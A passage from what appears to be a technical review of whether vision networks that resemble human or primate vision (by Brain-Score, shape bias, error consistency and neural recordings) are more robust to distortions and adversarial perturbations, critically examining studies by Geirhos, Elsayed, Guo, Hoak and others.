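Shape bias uses only the images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The model-vs-human test has 1,200 of them. If a model chooses the category of the shape on $S$ images and the category of the texture on $T$ images, its shape bias is

$$\frac{S}{S+T}.$$

People score 0.96. The formula leaves out every trial on which the model chose neither the shape category nor the texture category, so a model can have a strong shape bias while recognising very little. If it chose the shape on 90 images, the texture on 10 and neither on the remaining 1,100, its shape bias would be 0.90. A network that blurs or otherwise damages texture may score higher merely because it now makes other errors on images where it used to name the texture, so shape bias should be reported alongside accuracy.

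Wolff and colleagues list the three scores for people and several large models. Three of those models appear here, all without special image processing.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, trained on pictures with captions | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
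| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

ViT-22B classifies images by shape far more often than OpenCLIP, but its errors match people's no better. Imagen scores highest on both similarity measures but lowest on accuracy. Blurring the images before OpenCLIP classifies them raises both of its similarity scores without retraining, so neither score depends only on a network's weights.

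### Whether the measures agree with one another

If all these measures captured the same quantity, models that rank high on one should rank high on the others. Ahlert and colleagues tested this by correlating how different measures ranked the same models. They used 42 models that had both Brain-Score results and scores on a separate set of measures based on human similarity judgements. The behavioural measures agreed with one another much more than the neural measures did. For instance, a network that predicts V1 well is not necessarily among the better predictors of IT cortex. Ahlert and colleagues caution that 42 models are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

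Many of the behavioural benchmarks in Brain-Score come from the same 17 datasets and share images and observers, so they should agree whether or not they measure resemblance better than the neural benchmarks do. Low agreement among the neural measures may reflect real differences between brain regions, noisy recordings, or the fact that some measures fit a mapping between network and brain responses while others compare similarity structure.

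Disagreement within a group also changes what an overall average measures. Suppose that a group has four benchmarks, each with the same variance $\sigma^2$ across models, and that any two of them correlate at $r$. The variance of the group's average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\,r\right).$$

When the correlation between benchmarks is $r = 0.8$, their average has 85% of the variance of a single benchmark. At $r = 0.2$ it has 40%, because high and low scores partly cancel. If the two groups are then averaged with equal weight, the ranking mostly follows the group whose benchmarks correlate more strongly. This may partly explain why, as Hoak and colleagues note, an overall Brain-Score can overemphasise behaviour at the expense of neural similarity.

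Benchmarks with the same name can give different results. Brain-Score presents every image at a standard visual size, so it surrounds the model-vs-human images with a grey border, which shrinks the object. Wolff and colleagues report that, as a result, Brain-Score's error-consistency values do not match those from model-vs-human.

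## How robust human and monkey vision is

The argument for copying the visual system assumes that human vision is robust where networks are not. This was true for distorted images when researchers first made the comparison, but the strongest networks have since caught up. Researchers can't test people on adversarial perturbations in the same way they test networks. The closest substitute is an attack on recorded neurons in a monkey, which produced a result that the researchers who ran it had thought unlikely.

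### Accuracy on distorted images

In the 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that people had a small advantage over the three networks on low-contrast images and a larger one on noisy, blurred and rotated images. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, whereas people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories. A network trained on a particular distortion could outperform people on it, but not on unfamiliar distortions.

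In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 52 models on the 17 datasets of the model-vs-human test. Ninety observers supplied 85,120 trials. The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the datasets, mainly because they had been trained on more data. Ordinary ImageNet training uses about 1.3 million images, while these models were trained on 14 million to 940 million. One of them, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and beat people by a wide margin on average. Architecture also mattered, since vision transformers trained only on ImageNet did better than ordinary convolutional networks.

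People still outperformed models on five datasets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images with conflicting shape and texture. On these five, but not on the other twelve, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors. Part of this difference may arise because the maximum possible error consistency falls once a model is more accurate than people.

There are two objections to the claim that models have caught up with humans. The human observers saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time. Also, a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably been trained on some that were blurred, noisy or compressed, so the test is a weaker measure of how well it handles unfamiliar distortions.

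Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to deal with both. They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- mosaic, which rebuilds the image from tiles of other photographs;
- vertical lines, which redraws it in short bent strokes;
- glitched, which displaces strips of the image and shifts their colours;
- luminance checkerboard, which lightens and darkens alternate squares;
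- geometric shapes, which covers the image with circles, squares and stars;
- stickers, which covers it with small patches of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths. To check how unfamiliar the new images were, Li and colleagues measured their distance from LAION, a very large collection of web images, in the feature space of a CLIP network. The distance was about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Nineteen observers then classified images into 16 categories, completing 11,400 trials in total. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and received a small payment for high accuracy.

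The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score about 6%. The last column shows the highest score for each distortion among the 18 models with published results, so its entries come from different models.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 58.2 |
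| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 53.4 |

ResNet-50, the kind of network that inspired the original premise, scores far below the average person on every distortion. The best models are about level with the best person on the first three distortions and well ahead on the other three. EVA, a large vision transformer, was the best model overall, averaging 67.5% across all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%.

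These averages depend on which distortions the benchmark includes, and a set with more variants of the mosaic would have favoured people. The human sample is also small, since each observer worked through two distortions and only about six people saw each one. But the extra viewing time did not restore a general human advantage, although people did beat every model at the strongest setting of the vertical lines.

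The models may owe some of their success to cues that people ignore. At full strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise it from the background still visible between them. Error consistency between models and people stayed below about 0.45, which they take as further evidence that the two use different strategies. This evidence is weaker than it seems because each image had only one human viewer, so the experiment cannot show how consistent two people would have been with each other, and the same ceiling applies to the most accurate models.

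The model-vs-human data do contain that baseline, because several people saw the same images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 of its datasets with 31 models. They wanted to compare distortions at equal difficulty, and there is no natural way to say how much blur equals how much loss of contrast. Their solution was to measure every condition by its effect on people. If $a$ is an observer's accuracy and $\ell = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ is its logit, the score of a condition is

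$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\ell_{\text{distorted}} - \bar\ell_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}},$$

where the bars are averages over observers and $s$ is the standard deviation on undistorted images. Undistorted images gave a mean logit of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, so a condition in which every observer scored 50% would get $\Delta = -2.14/0.28 = -7.6$.

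The scores fell into four clusters: a reference group that people find about as easy as clean images, a near regime of moderate difficulty, a far regime of severe difficulty, and an extreme regime in which people are guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the extreme regime, where there is no human skill to compare models with. For the near and far regimes, they combined error consistency with a stricter measure of whether two observers who both get an image wrong choose the same wrong category. They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people.

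Models that learn from pictures with text, such as CLIP, agreed with people most consistently across the two regimes. In the near regime, these models and convolutional networks both agreed with people more than vision transformers did. In the far regime, vision transformers did about as well as the text-trained models. Convolutional networks fell behind both, and their error consistency dropped almost to zero under strong blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as much as two people agreed with each other. How humanlike a network appears can therefore depend on how hard the test images are.

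The study doesn't establish why the families differ, because the text-trained models also had far more training data and the transformer group includes an EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. It also had only four observers per condition. Still, together with LAION-C, it limits what can be concluded from human robustness. People are more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks, and their accuracy drops more evenly across distortions than most models' does. But an engineer who only wants high accuracy on corrupted images can already exceed human accuracy with models that fail differently from people.

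### Adversarial images shown to people

*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, 2021) states that people are not vulnerable to the attacks that fool networks. This is a common assumption, but hardly any experiment could have refuted it. A white-box attack needs the gradient of the loss, which nobody can compute for a brain. Trying random changes is hopeless because a standard 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values to alter.

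Researchers have instead computed perturbations on networks and shown the results to people. This is a black-box transfer attack, and a network that had survived only transfer attacks would not count as robust. Lonnqvist and colleagues also report the psychologist Chaz Firestone's more general argument that comparing people with networks is fair only if each works under the other's limits and the task suits both.

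Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, slightly altered 40 photographs so that AlexNet mislabelled each one with more than 99% confidence. Three people viewed the originals and the altered versions in an fMRI scanner. They recognised the altered objects easily, and activity in their early visual areas largely followed what they perceived. The human brain evidently resists perturbations designed to fool AlexNet, but most other systems might too, and the experiment did not test perturbations designed to fool the brain.

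Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave adversarial perturbations a better chance of transferring to people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They gave each network a first layer that blurs the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. They showed each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of masks, which leaves the brain little time for feedback. Thirty-eight people chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

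People were less accurate on the perturbed images than on clean ones. Any added pattern might have that effect by making the picture harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also added the same perturbations upside down, which keeps the pattern but breaks its alignment with the image. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the perturbed images than on the clean ones, and 22 did worse on the perturbed images than on those with the flipped pattern. Averaged over all trials, the difference between the perturbed and flipped versions was clear for two of the three pairs of categories and borderline for the third, spiders and snakes.

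In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, a person might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted category more often than chance for all three pairs. Poor image quality alone could not have shifted their answers towards the targeted category, so the perturbations must have carried some information that human vision uses.

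The perturbations were large, however. Elsayed and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by 32 steps out of 255, and by 40 in the forced-error condition, whereas the usual budget for ImageNet is four. In the $\ell_2$ norm, changing every value by 32 steps amounts to 48.7 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, object that an attacker with a budget above 20 could paste another object into the picture. The experiment shows that human perception can be pushed in a direction computed on networks, but at a budget far larger than is needed to fool networks without special training.

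Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally stopped working when people had unlimited time to look at the images. They suggest that feedback and sideways connections in the brain, which need time to act, might make people robust. But they also suggest that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable to different perturbations, which an attack computed on networks without feedback would not find.

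### Attacks on neurons in monkey IT cortex

Guo and colleagues found a way to design adversarial attacks that directly target neurons in the brain. They knew of only a few earlier studies of adversarial effects in people or monkeys, including Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). None of these had measured how sensitive neurons are to perturbations as small as those used in machine-learning research.

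They recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of a monkey, each site picking up the combined activity of nearby neurons. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to image $x$, its sensitivity at budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change in response that any perturbation within the budget can produce, averaged over images and divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the site's responses to clean images:

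$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big].$$

A value of 1 means the attack changes the response by about as much as it typically varies from one photograph to another. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ removes the units, so spikes per second in a brain can be compared with activations in a network.

The maximum requires gradients, which the brain does not supply. Guo and colleagues therefore built a surrogate, a network that predicts the responses of the 21 sites, and attacked that. The surrogate consisted of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, cut off at a late layer, with a linear mapping from that layer to the sites. The experiment then went through a cycle:

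1. For each site, run PGD on the surrogate to find the perturbation that should raise or lower the site's response most.
2. Show the clean and perturbed images to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each, in shuffled order, while it keeps its gaze still.
3. Count the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each image appears.
4. Retrain the whole surrogate on these responses, and start again the next day with new images.

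The cycle ran for six days, and the attacks kept improving. At the smallest budget, $\epsilon = 1$, the change in response was 2.7 times as large on the last day as on the second. Random noise and blends with other images had much weaker effects, which may be why neuroscientists had not noticed this sensitivity.

Recording noise could have inflated the result, because two noisy measurements differ even when nothing has changed. To guard against this, Guo and colleagues counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's surrogate had predicted, and as negative if it went the other way. This makes the estimate too low whenever the surrogate gets the direction wrong.

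For comparison, they attacked units in the last layer before the classifier of three networks. For these units, they had the true gradients and could keep the best of 100 attempts for each image. In a ResNet-50 with standard training, the perturbations changed a unit's response by more than ten times its normal variation. The IT sites were roughly ten times less sensitive, but units in the other two networks, which were adversarially trained, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

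The perturbations that produced these effects were tiny. A budget of $\epsilon=1$ is smaller than the change from black to white in a single pixel, which measures $\sqrt 3 = 1.73$. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people online pairs of images in quick succession and asked whether the two were identical. At $\epsilon=1$, people detected the perturbations with 51% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A budget of about 4 on average was enough to make a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally responds to its most preferred one. At $\epsilon = 10$, the response rose to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category, although the altered image usually did not look like that category.

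### What the recordings leave open

The most obvious weakness of the experiment is that the attack used a surrogate. Because the surrogate is imperfect, so are the perturbations it finds, and the IT sites must be at least as sensitive as measured. The measurement is therefore a lower bound. A better attack could only make the neurons compare less favorably with the robust networks, so this weakness doesn't support the view that the brain is more robust.

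The conclusion is also limited because the data come from only 21 sites in one animal. The two robust networks were trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations, the same kind used in the test, and the experiment did not test fog, blur or unfamiliar drawing styles. The comparison also depends on the scale $\sigma_i$, since a site or unit that varies little between clean images will look more sensitive to the same absolute change.

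Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why primates seem to recognise objects robustly even though their individual neurons are fragile. Primates' behaviour may also be fragile, and would fail under an attack designed for it. Or some mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later area that receives their output.

A population could do this through averaging. Suppose that a later area averages the responses of $N$ sites, and that a perturbation aimed at one site shifts all of them by the same amount $s$ but in random directions. The shifts mostly cancel, so the average typically moves by only $s/\sqrt N$, which is a tenth of $s$ for 100 sites. An attacker who aimed at the average might find a perturbation that shifts all the sites the same way, which would move the average by the full $s$. Attacks on one site at a time cannot show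 whether any small perturbation shifts the sites together. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks, so two systems with equally sensitive units can differ widely in robust accuracy.

The correction could also take time. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second with its gaze fixed, and the spike count ended at 170 milliseconds. Normally an animal moves its eyes, which changes where any perturbation falls on the retina, and later feedback can revise the early response. The results of Elsayed and colleagues with brief images fit this explanation, but they also fit the alternative that perturbations from networks without feedback transfer poorly to a brain that has time to use feedback.

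This is a problem for the second premise, that the source of human robustness lies in the representations that experimenters record. Most neural similarity scores use average responses to brief, static images. If robustness comes from the way later areas combine IT responses, or from feedback and eye movements, a network could lack it even after matching those averages perfectly. The scores could also miss a source within the early IT response, because two systems can respond identically to a set of ordinary photographs and still differ greatly in how much their responses change when the pixels change slightly.

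## Whether more similar models are more robust

The simplest test of the argument is to score many existing networks for both similarity and robustness and check whether the more similar ones are more robust. This needs no new training, since researchers have published hundreds of networks. If similarity had a large effect on robustness, the two scores should normally show some correlation.

### Similarity to V1

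In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues published the correlation that made the claim prominent, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They compared 30 convolutional networks. Most had ordinary ImageNet training, and three were ResNet-50s with adversarial training. For each network, they measured how well a linear mapping predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images of textures and noise.

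They then attacked every network with PGD under three norms and averaged the resulting accuracies. The budgets were 1/1020 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, 0.15 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and 40 in the $\ell_1$ norm, which sums the absolute changes to all pixel values. Networks that explained more of the variance in V1 were more accurate under attack. The correlation was 0.85, so the variance explained in V1 accounts for 72% ($0.85^2$) of the variance in accuracy across networks.

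| Analysis | Networks | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 30 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy | 30 | 0.94 | 88% |
| Without the adversarially trained networks | 27 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Attacks four times as strong | 30 | 0.82 | 67% |

Dividing by clean accuracy strengthened the correlation, so the result does not simply reflect better classifiers doing better at everything. It also does not depend entirely on the three adversarially trained networks, although they explained more V1 variance than any of the others. The result for stronger attacks is less informative. At four times the original budgets, ordinary networks all have low accuracy and differ little, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between the three adversarially trained networks and the rest.

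The original attack budgets were extremely small. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/1020 is a quarter of one step in an 8-bit pixel value, so rounding the attacked image's pixel values to whole numbers would restore the original image. Dapello and colleagues chose such weak attacks because ordinary networks still differ in robustness at that strength. The correlation therefore applies to attacks that would be trivial for nearly all practical defences. It was still strong enough to prompt the design of VOneNets, networks whose first stage is a fixed model of V1.

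### A larger sample from Brain-Score

Hoak and colleagues looked for the same relation in a much larger and more varied set of models, using a stronger attack. Brain-Score had results for 434 models, of which 240 were publicly available. The researchers removed 89 of these because they didn't fit the ImageNet task or because gradient masking prevented a proper attack. They then removed seven VOneNets that AutoAttack could not handle for a similar reason, leaving 144 models. They used 105 of the 106 benchmarks, since one had no valid score for any of these models.

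For each model, they averaged the benchmark scores within each of the three groups (neural, behavioural and engineering) and compared the averages with accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives the share of variance in robust accuracy that each average explains, with the p-value in brackets.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% (0.0008) | 4.0% (0.03) | 2.9% (0.07) |
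| Behavioural | 5.7% (0.009) | 0.2% (0.66) | 0.0% (0.88) |
| Engineering | 19.4% (below 0.0001) | 7.4% (0.003) | 2.3% (0.10) |

The engineering scores predict robustness best at the two smaller attack budgets, but they are a poor measure of resemblance to a visual system. All three relations weaken as the attack gets stronger, and at 1/255 none is statistically significant. The p-values are consistent with samples of about 115 to 120 models, not 144, so some models probably lacked the scores needed for an average.

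An earlier version of the study by Hoak and colleagues, with 118 models, gave higher maxima of 13% for neural scores, 7.1% for behavioural scores and 27% for engineering scores. The neural correlation was significant at all three budgets there. The figures evidently depend on which models are in the sample.

The smallest budget here is the same as the $\ell_\infty$ budget in the 2020 study, but similarity explains 9.4% of the variance rather than 72%. The attacks and models differ, but the similarity scores differ most. The 2020 study used a single set of V1 recordings, while this one averaged dozens of benchmarks covering four brain areas. In the earlier version by Hoak and colleagues, one of the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with robustness was a linear fit to V1 responses to textures, much like the benchmark in the 2020 study. The V1 result may therefore partly hold without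 extending to neural similarity in general.

A weak correlation can also come from noisy scores. If only half the variance in a similarity score reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.43 with robustness will appear as about 0.30. Neural scores may also miss the differences that matter for robustness. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, a conference abstract, describes networks fitted to predict fMRI responses in high-level visual areas. The networks predicted responses to new images about equally well, but differed much more in how far adversarial image changes of 3/255 altered their predictions. The normalised variance between models was 0.002 for accuracy and 0.025 for sensitivity to attack. However, the study measured how attacks changed predicted brain responses, not how they changed a network's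 choice of label.

### The benchmarks that stood out

Hoak and colleagues suspected that the averages hid stronger relations, so they correlated each benchmark with robust accuracy separately. Among the neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT cortex correlated most strongly at the two smaller budgets. At 1/255, the strongest correlation was for a linear fit to V2 responses to textures, while benchmarks based on fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations.

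Many behavioural benchmarks also correlated negatively with robustness at the larger budgets. The main exceptions, at the smallest budget, were two groups of tests with silhouettes and distorted shapes. People find objects hard to recognise when the overall shape is broken up, and networks that had the same difficulty tended to be more robust. Among the engineering benchmarks, shape bias and two closely related scores kept the most positive correlations with robustness at 1/255.

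The researchers conclude that robust models rely more on shape and process texture more like people do. They recommend making models more similar to people in these ways to improve robustness.

This reading is based on a search through 315 correlations (105 benchmarks at three budgets), and Hoak and colleagues report no correction for the number of comparisons. If no benchmark were related to robustness, about 16 of the 315 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A strict correction would require a correlation of roughly 0.31 in a sample of 144. Hoak and colleagues plot their results on a colour scale marked from −0.4 to 0.4, so the strongest correlations may well remain significant after the correction, but many of the weaker ones would not.

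The ranking of the benchmarks is uncertain. With 144 models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.25 to 0.53 for a correlation of 0.4, and 0.14 to 0.44 for a correlation of 0.3, so a different sample of models could easily rank other benchmarks highest. The shape benchmarks also overlap heavily, so their results are closer to one finding than to three. The V2 benchmark measures how well a network predicts neural responses to texture images, and a high score does not establish that the network uses texture as people do when it recognises an object.

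The two versions of the study also report opposite overall patterns. In the earlier version, neural benchmarks had the more stable and more positive correlations as attacks grew stronger, while engineering benchmarks ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The later version swaps these descriptions. It also uses rank correlations instead of ordinary ones, but that seems unlikely to explain a complete reversal.

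Hoak and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map in which models with similar benchmark scores lie close together. At the smallest budget, the robust models formed a tight cluster and many fragile ones were scattered. The researchers infer that a specific kind of similarity leads to robustness. But one would also expect a tight cluster if the robust models had learned in the same way, and the sample included adversarially trained models.

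### How a few robust models can create a correlation

A shared training method can make similarity and robustness correlate across models. In an invented example, 14 of 144 models are adversarially trained. Under attack, these 14 keep 50% accuracy and the other 130 keep none. The 14 also score higher on a similarity benchmark, by an average of one within-group standard deviation. Within each group, the benchmark has no relation to robustness.

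Let $p = 14/144 = 0.097$ be the share of adversarially trained models and $d = 1$ the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The difference adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance of the benchmark scores, and the variance that the benchmark explains in robust accuracy is

$$r^2 = \frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1 + p(1-p)d^2} = \frac{0.088}{1.088} \approx 0.08.$$

So the benchmark explains about 8% of the variance, with a p-value below 0.001, even though choosing the higher-scoring of two ordinary models would gain no robustness. If the 14 scored two standard deviations higher, it would explain 26%. These values are close to some that Hoak and colleagues report. That doesn't prove that their correlations arose in this way. The obvious check would be to analyze models with and without adversarial training separately, but they don't report those results.

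Model families cause a related problem. A ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 share a design and usually a training procedure, so they tend to have similar scores on everything. The usual p-value treats them as independent observations. If $N$ models come in families of $m$, and two members of a family correlate at $\rho_x$ in similarity and $\rho_y$ in robustness, the sample is worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

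independent models. With families of six and correlations of 0.7, 144 models are worth about 42. A benchmark would then need to explain about 9% of the variance to be significant at the 5% level, where 144 independent models would need less than 3%. The 27 networks left in the V1 study after removing the adversarially trained ones raise the same concern, since several belong to the same families.

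### Networks with the same architecture

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) held architecture constant by comparing 48 versions of ResNet-50. The versions were trained by different methods, including adversarial training, various ways of altering the training images, and contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise altered copies of the same image. All 48 were trained only on images from ImageNet.

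Two of these networks show that a training method can strongly affect one kind of robustness while leaving another almost unchanged. They differ only in a small amount of adversarial training, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on common corruptions | Accuracy under PGD at 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget of zero | 75.8% | 40.9% | 18.9% |
| Training budget of 0.05 | 75.6% | 41.7% | 46.9% |

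Gavrikov and Keuper measured specific traits that distinguish people from networks, rather than using an overall similarity score. The first was shape bias. They also measured how much accuracy a network keeps when it sees only the coarse, low-frequency content of an image or only the fine, high-frequency content. The last trait was the critical band, the range of spatial frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. This range is about one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide in people and wider in networks.

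If Hoak and colleagues' interpretation were right, shape bias should predict robustness within groups of similarly trained models. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness to attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5, well below the human value of 0.96. Among the other networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant relation between shape bias and robustness to either attacks or corruptions. Shape bias was related only to accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and stylised images, where texture is misleading or absent. Across all 48 networks, those with a stronger shape bias had lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

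The frequency measures also gave mixed results. Networks that kept more accuracy on coarse images were more robust to attacks, but across the whole set this trait was not meaningfully related to the other kinds of generalisation. Networks that made some use of fine detail, a less human trait, were more accurate on clean, corrupted and stylised images but less accurate under attack. The width of the critical band had opposite relations to adversarial robustness and to accuracy on clean and corrupted images. The band's centre frequency did not predict any kind of accuracy or robustness.

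Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of these traits explains generalisation as a whole, and that many correlations from earlier work disappear once the architecture is fixed. But their null results are not decisive. With 48 networks, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant, and the threshold is higher still in the subgroups. The adversarially trained networks were also very alike, differing only in the norm and size of the training attack. Gavrikov and Keuper accept that a trait might still help in combination with others.

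### Human similarity judgements and distribution shift

A broader behavioural score might predict robustness better than a single trait does. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 models with more than 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people about how similar pairs of images look. They expected a U-shaped relation, in which models very similar or very dissimilar to people would perform better than those in between.

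Their reasoning starts with a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to A or to B?" Suppose the two disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of such questions. The information the student gets from each answer, in bits, is

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

With no disagreement, each answer provides one bit of information. At 10% disagreement it provides 0.53 bits, and at 50% it provides none. But at 90% it provides 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that the answers are nearly always wrong can reverse them. The theory is mainly about learning from a few examples, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths extend it to distribution shift less formally.

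They tested the models on three sets of unusual images: ImageNet-A, natural photographs chosen because most networks misclassify them; ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions; and ImageNet-Sketch. They describe ImageNet-A as a test of "natural adversarial" robustness, although its photographs contain no computed perturbations. The table shows average accuracy for three groups of five models, chosen by how well their similarities correlate with the human judgements.

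| Test images | Five most similar models | Five nearest the average | Five least similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The differences are large and follow the expected U shape. But these are raw accuracies from 15 models, and better classifiers tend to do better on all three tests. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore used all 491 models and adjusted for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. They then correlated accuracy on the unusual images with the squared distance of each model's similarity score from the average score. The correlations were significant but ranged from 0.11 to 0.24, which corresponds to 1% to 6% of the variance.

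A squared distance is large at both ends of the scale, so these correlations support a U-shaped relationship but cannot by themselves show that more similar models are more robust. They also match the theory only loosely, because the formula puts the low point of the U at 50% disagreement, whereas the analysis puts it at the average model, whatever that model's level of disagreement.

Differences between model families could produce the U without any such mechanism. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that all the BEiT models, a family of vision transformers, had very low similarity to people but learned well from a few examples. Nearly all the NFNets, a family of convolutional networks, had high similarity and did moderately or very well at this task. Almost all the MobileNets, small networks for phones, had low to medium similarity and did poorly. If the families differ in the same way on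 unusual images, two strong families at the ends of the similarity scale and a weak one nearer the middle would be enough to produce the U.

### Clean accuracy and training data

Clean accuracy confounds nearly every correlation between similarity and performance on shifted images. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, used CKA to compare 594 vision models with fMRI responses to natural scenes. Similarity to the brain correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on ImageNet-R, 0.53 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.46 on ImageNet-A. The correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was also 0.53, so these figures alone are not good evidence that brain-like models generalise better.

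A partial correlation estimates what would remain among models with equal clean accuracy. If $r_{sr}$ is the correlation between similarity and shifted accuracy, $r_{sc}$ between similarity and clean accuracy, and $r_{cr}$ between the two accuracies, it is

$$r_{sr\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sr} - r_{sc}\,r_{cr}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{cr}^2)}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that clean accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-R correlate at 0.9. Controlling for clean accuracy then reduces the correlation between brain similarity and accuracy on ImageNet-R from 0.52 to 0.12. In Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50 study, clean accuracy correlated at 0.79 on average with the other tests, excluding stylised images and adversarial attacks, on which performance did not track clean accuracy.

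The adjustment assumes linear relations, but accuracy on ImageNet-A is close to zero for an ordinary ResNet-50 and can exceed 50% for the strongest models. A straight line fits such a curve poorly, so the adjusted scores still contain differences between weak and strong models, which can appear to be an effect of similarity.

The direction of the relationship between clean accuracy and brain similarity depends on how similarity is measured. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* measures whether a model and a monkey's brain make the same trial-by-trial distinctions in a classification task, ignoring whatever is irrelevant to the task. By this measure, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to monkeys. If higher accuracy also improves performance on shifted images, brain similarity could appear to help robustness on one measure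 and harm it on another, even in the same set of models.

Measuring effective robustness addresses this problem more directly. It is how much a model's accuracy on out-of-distribution images exceeds what its accuracy on clean images predicts. In the conference abstract *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared effective robustness with similarity to fMRI responses across 70 ImageNet-trained models. Models with higher effective robustness to texture changes were more similar to the early visual areas V1 and V2, whether participants saw natural or synthetic images. For V4 and IT cortex, similarity correlated with robustness only when participants saw synthetic images.

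The result for early areas is more convincing because it held for both kinds of image. If the relation for higher areas is real, the usual practice of recording responses to natural photographs would have missed it. The abstract gives no coefficients, and with four brain areas, two kinds of image and several robustness tests, some correlations could have arisen by chance. Effective robustness also does not adjust for training method. Adversarially trained models can score well on it, as Taori and colleagues found with video frames, so a few of them could create a correlation here too.

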